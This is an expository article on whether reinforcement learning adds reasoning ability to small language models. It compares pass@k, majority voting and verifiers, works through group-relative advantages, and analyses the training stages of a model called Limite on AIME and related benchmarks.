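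Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked for lucky guesses by hand. They read every solution that reached the right answer on the 25 GSM8K problems that a base model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of these problems, at least one solution was sound. The same was true of 5 out of 6 AIME 2024 problems, excluding one unclear case. They tested newer models than Llama-2, but their result suggests that rare successes on grade-school problems mostly come from real reasoning. Six problems are too few to draw the same conclusion about AIME.

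### Choosing an answer without the key

Pass@k assumes that someone with the answer key picks out the correct attempt. In an exam or in real use there is no key, and the simplest substitute is a majority vote, which returns the most common answer.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how much voting recovers. They tested Qwen3-4B on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, both as a base model and after reinforcement learning. The voting scores in the table are averages of their results for the four years, in percent.

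| Version of Qwen3-4B | One attempt | Vote over 16 attempts | Any of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.3 | 25.8 | 40.0 |

In both rows, voting recovers about a third of the difference between one attempt and a perfect choice among 16. Voting helps when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, so it can't help with the rarely solved problems that make pass@256 so high. A right answer with a 2% chance per attempt turns up about five times in 256 attempts and loses the vote to any wrong answer that turns up six times.

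A verifier, or reward model, can select a correct answer even when few attempts reach it, because it scores each solution individually. Developers train it on solutions labelled right or wrong, then use it to pick the attempt with the highest score. However, each additional attempt adds another chance that the verifier will mistakenly give a wrong solution a high score.

Xu and colleagues had VibeThinker-3B check its own work, one claim at a time. The model solves a problem 32 times and lists the five claims on which each solution most depends. It then tries to refute each claim and gives it a 1 if it survives and a 0 if it doesn't. The reliability of solution $k$ is the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power:

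$$r_k = \left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} v_{k,m}\right)^{5}.$$

The procedure adds up the reliabilities of all solutions with the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

Suppose that 20 of the 32 solutions give the answer 72 and the other 12 give 84. The 20 solutions share the same two bad claims out of five, so each has a reliability of $(3/5)^5 \approx 0.078$. Of the 12 solutions, six have no bad claims, for a reliability of 1, and six have one, for $(4/5)^5 \approx 0.328$. The totals are about 1.6 for 72 and 8.0 for 84, so the procedure returns 84, whereas a majority vote would return 72. Adding up the shares of good claims without the fifth power would also return 72, by 12 to 10.8. The fifth power changes the result because it sharply reduces a solution's weight for each bad claim.

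This check raised VibeThinker-3B's score on AIME 2026 from 94.3% to 97.1%, averaged over eight runs of the whole procedure. The gain is less than one problem out of 30, but it removes about half of the remaining errors. The score rose from 89.3% to 95.4% on the February 2025 HMMT and from 76.4% to 80.6% on IMO-AnswerBench's olympiad problems. Xu and colleagues give no score for a plain vote over the same 32 attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from checking claims rather than from having 32 attempts.

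### Many attempts or a larger model?

Repeated sampling takes computation that a larger model could have used instead. Generating 32 solutions with a 3-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as generating one solution of the same length with a dense 96-billion-parameter model, not counting any computation used to check the solutions. A fair test therefore gives both models the same total computation, which allows the smaller model more attempts.

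Zhang and colleagues' results allow such a comparison, though they did not make it. They also tested Qwen3-8B. Two attempts by the 4-billion-parameter model take about as much computation as one attempt of the same length by the 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of the 120 AIME problems that each model solved at least once.

| Versions compared | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
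| Base models, 128 and 64 attempts | 52.5 | 50.2 |
| Base models, 256 and 128 attempts | 61.6 | 58.1 |
| After reinforcement learning, 128 and 64 attempts | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, 256 and 128 attempts | 61.4 | 60.6 |

Qwen3-4B roughly ties with Qwen3-8B, a model twice its size, when a perfect judge picks out the right answer from its attempts, but it falls behind without one. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B scored 25.8% with a vote over 16 attempts, while Qwen3-8B scored 28.3% with a single attempt, using about an eighth of the computation.

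A good verifier can make up for a large difference in model size, at least on easy problems. In the paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter model attempt each problem 100 times and used a trained verifier to choose among the answers. This method slightly outscored a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. But the 100 attempts took more than three times as much computation as the larger model's single attempt, so the result does not show an advantage at equal compute.

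More attempts can therefore make up for fewer parameters only where something can check whether an answer is correct. Test cases do this for computer programs, and Lean does it for formal proofs. For an ordinary exam question, the checker is usually another language model, which has its own weaknesses. Prignano and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a controlling model could send a question to many copies of Limite and combine the most promising lines of reasoning.

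### Learning from eight attempts

Reinforcement learning is meant to make the right answer likely enough that no search is needed. Most small models use a group-relative form, in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem and learns from the differences between them.

Limite made eight attempts per problem. A program gave each attempt a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average:

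$$A_i = R_i - \bar R.$$

Training then raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. The last column of the table gives the sum of the absolute values of all eight advantages, a rough measure of how much the model can learn from the group.

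| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed, because every reward then equals the group's average and every advantage is zero. Many versions of the method also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but that doesn't help in this case.

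This limits how much a small model can learn by practising on hard problems. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, eight attempts will all fail 85% of the time, even though the model would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Prignano and colleagues therefore discarded groups of attempts that all failed or all succeeded. They also tested new problems on the current version of Limite and favoured those it solved about half the time.

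Xu and colleagues built the same preference into VibeThinker-3B's training. They multiplied the advantages for each problem by a weight,

$$w = e^{-\gamma D},$$

where $D$ measures how far the model's success rate on the problem is from 50%, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the weight falls. A problem that the model solves half the time gets the full weight of 1. As the table shows, such problems already have the largest total advantage, so the weight strengthens a preference that the method has anyway.

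The answer key has to be right too, because a wrong key rewards mistakes and penalises correct solutions. For Limite, Prignano and colleagues had a language model write each new problem and a program to compute its answer. They ran the program again separately and kept the problem only if the two answers agreed. A second generator filled templates with new numbers and wording, which is much faster but produces less varied problems.

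Rewards can also teach a model to be brief. After training VibeThinker-3B for accuracy, Xu and colleagues moved some of the reward from longer correct solutions to shorter ones. If the only two correct solutions to a problem had 10,000 and 30,000 tokens, the reward for the shorter one would rise from 1 to 1.2 and the reward for the longer one would fall from 1 to 0.8. Wrong solutions still got 0, regardless of length.

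Small models can keep improving during long periods of reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes about 16,000 GPU hours of such training on the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The training covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Average pass@1 improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on the logic puzzles.

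The main obstacle was that the model's answers became too alike. When all the attempts at a problem take the same approach, they tend to succeed or fail together and so stop providing a training signal. NVIDIA countered this by sampling more randomly and penalising the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. When progress stalled, the team replaced the reference copy with a more recent one.

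### What moved Limite from 82% to 94%

Limite went through six stages after pretraining. Its score on AIME 2026 rose from 81.7% after the first stage to 94.0% after the last, and its score on the Apex Shortlist rose from 23.3% to 50.8%. In Prignano and colleagues' main table, the model could use up to 61,440 tokens per answer in the first four stages and 126,976 in the last two. The higher limit may explain some of the apparent gain from the first round of reinforcement learning, which looks like one of the most productive stages in that table.

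The next table shows the appendix's scores at both limits, in percent. Prignano and colleagues estimated the two scores marked ≈ by cutting off longer answers at the short limit.

| Stage | AIME 2026, short limit | AIME 2026, long limit | Apex Shortlist, short limit | Apex Shortlist, long limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from VibeThinker-3B | 81.7 | 81.8 | 23.3 | 25.3 |
| Preference training on pairs of solutions | 83.5 | 91.3 | 21.8 | 34.5 |
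| First reinforcement learning run | 87.5 | 88.5 | 33.4 | 35.2 |
| Second reinforcement learning run | 87.4 | 87.0 | 32.1 | 30.1 |
| Fine-tuning on weak areas | ≈90.4 | 91.4 | ≈38.2 | 43.4 |
| Third reinforcement learning run | – | 94.0 | – | 50.8 |

At the short limit, the first run of reinforcement learning added 4 points on AIME and almost 12 on the Apex Shortlist. At the long limit, it lowered the AIME score by nearly 3 points and raised the Apex Shortlist score by less than one. The most likely explanation is that the run taught Limite to finish within the short limit without making it better at mathematics. Preference training had made its solutions longer, so many probably ran into that limit, and the first run then shortened them again. The shorter solutions are still useful because they take less computation.

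The second run slightly worsened results at the long limit. Prignano and colleagues used unusually high learning rates to save time. In both runs the rewards collapsed when they trained for too long, so they went back to earlier checkpoints.

The third run added 2.7 points on AIME and 7.4 on the Apex Shortlist in only 59 updates, with the same limit before and after. In the first two runs, every token in a solution received the same advantage, even if a single bad step spoiled an otherwise good solution. For the third, the team trained a copy of Limite as a critic to estimate the chance of success after each token. These estimates can be used to assign more of the credit or blame to the steps that changed that chance.

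Prignano and colleagues attribute the improvement to the critic together with the better starting point, but they report no run without the critic. The third run also doubled the earlier runs' limit on answer length during training, and the model's Apex solutions grew from about 54,000 tokens to 75,000, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

At the long limit, the three reinforcement learning runs together lowered the AIME score by 1.6 points and raised the Apex score by 3.0. The two stages that used other models' solutions added 13.9 points on AIME and 22.5 on Apex. These sums somewhat understate the contribution of reinforcement learning, because some of the fine-tuning data came from Limite itself after its second run. Still, Limite's results give little support to the idea that a very small model reached 94% mainly through reinforcement learning.

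### Does practice add ability?

Prignano and colleagues believe that reinforcement learning in their setting mostly reinforces what the model can already do. Their view draws heavily on work by Yue and colleagues, who compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on six sets of mathematics problems. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

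With one attempt per problem, the trained versions did better on every test. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

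Training can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts. For example, suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises its chance on one to 60% but lowers it to zero on the other. The average score for one attempt triples, from 10% to 30%, but over 256 attempts the model solves one problem instead of two.

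Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning methods make a model better at finding solutions already within its reach but add no new kinds of reasoning. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. By contrast, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so distillation had apparently taught it new methods.

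Luck may explain some of the base models' success when they are given many attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the base version of Qwen3-4B gave an average of 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts at an AIME problem, compared with 8.0 after reinforcement learning. A model that gives more varied answers is more likely to hit the right one by chance. Old AIME papers are also online, and a model that has partly memorized an answer can produce it once in 256 attempts. But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

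### A few decisions in each solution

More recently, Zhang and colleagues studied what the training changes within a solution. They generated text with the base version of Qwen3-4B, but used the trained version's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

Making the base model start every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening word, recovered 35% of the gain. One word can hardly teach mathematics, so the base model must already have been capable of that part of the gain. But the trained model had also learned when a check was worth making, and copying its habits by rule did not work. It writes "Wait" about six times per answer, often just before it checks something, yet forcing the word into the base model's answers at fixed kinds of places cut the base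 model's score from 10.0% to 4.5%.

The mixture of the two models also solved more problems within 256 attempts (67.5%) than either the base model (61.6%) or the trained model (61.4%). Its lead over the trained model is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the base model could be. The trained model seems to have learned good decisions but lost some of the base model's variety, so its own pass@256 understates what it learned. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not show that reinforcement learning creates solutions the base model could never have found.

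Chess gives a clearer view because the best move in a puzzle is known and a model's probability for every legal move is easy to calculate. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of analysis, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

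On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves more often on the harder puzzles, which helps explain why the larger models' scores over 16 attempts barely improved.

Shen and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen existing preferences. It conflicts less with Yue and colleagues' findings than it seems to, since a step with a probability of 3% is rare in one attempt but almost certain to appear in 256. Repeated sampling helps much less when a solution needs several rare steps. If each of three steps has a 2% chance, the whole solution has a chance of 8 in a million, and 256 attempts would find it about 0.2% of the time. If practice on easier problems raised each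 step to 50%, the model would find the solution in one attempt out of eight, even though it could already produce every step before that practice.

That possibility is the best argument that reinforcement learning can add ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that standard training gets no signal from problems the model never solves, which are the ones where it most needs new methods. The paper sorts problems by whether the model solves them readily, only after many attempts or not at all, and argues that training in a suitable order can extend the range of problems the model can solve.

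NVIDIA researchers also argue in *ProRL* that long enough training expands the set of problems a model can solve. The gains in *Scaling Up RL* don't settle whether this is true, because they are in pass@1, which both sides expect to improve. Most of the runs that Yue and colleagues studied were much shorter than NVIDIA's, so they don't show whether longer training would change the result.

### What this means for small models

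If reinforcement learning mainly sharpens abilities a model already has, then pretraining and distillation limit what a small model can solve, though it can still perform well below that limit. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of the AIME problems on one attempt and 61% within 256. Even allowing for luck, better training could probably double its single-attempt score without teaching it anything new. Yue and colleagues found a similar shortfall of more than 40 points for all six training algorithms they compared.

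On this view, a developer with a weak small model should improve its pretraining before doing much reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues tested this by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model mainly on mathematical text and saving 14 versions of it between 10 and 200 billion tokens. The versions with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after the same amount of it. In the chess experiments, the rate of improvement depended more on the amount of pretraining text than on the number of parameters, which is encouraging for small models.

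*Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that a short stage of later training can't supply basic reasoning skills that pretraining left weak, and that even full fine-tuning fails unless it runs for about as long as pretraining. In the paper's 8-billion-parameter models, the simplest kind of two-step reasoning without written steps began to appear only after a trillion tokens. The paper recommends including worked reasoning in the pretraining text from early on. Limite's developers did this, which may be why only 236 billion tokens of pretraining gave the model so much reasoning skill for later training to build on.

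If reinforcement learning does add ability, small models could surpass their larger teacher models by training on problems in a good order, and the objection that their skill is borrowed would weaken over time. The clearest evidence would be a small model that, after long training without a teacher, solved new problems that its base model had failed in thousands of attempts, with solutions that a person had checked and found correct.

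The experiments so far suggest that the gains come mostly from sharpening, though some may come from new combinations of old steps. Either way, small models have the most difficulty improving on research questions. A model can't learn from a group of attempts that all fail, and practice on competition problems can't reward it for knowing a theorem it never read. At the long limit, Limite's three reinforcement learning runs together added less than 3 points on ArXivMath.
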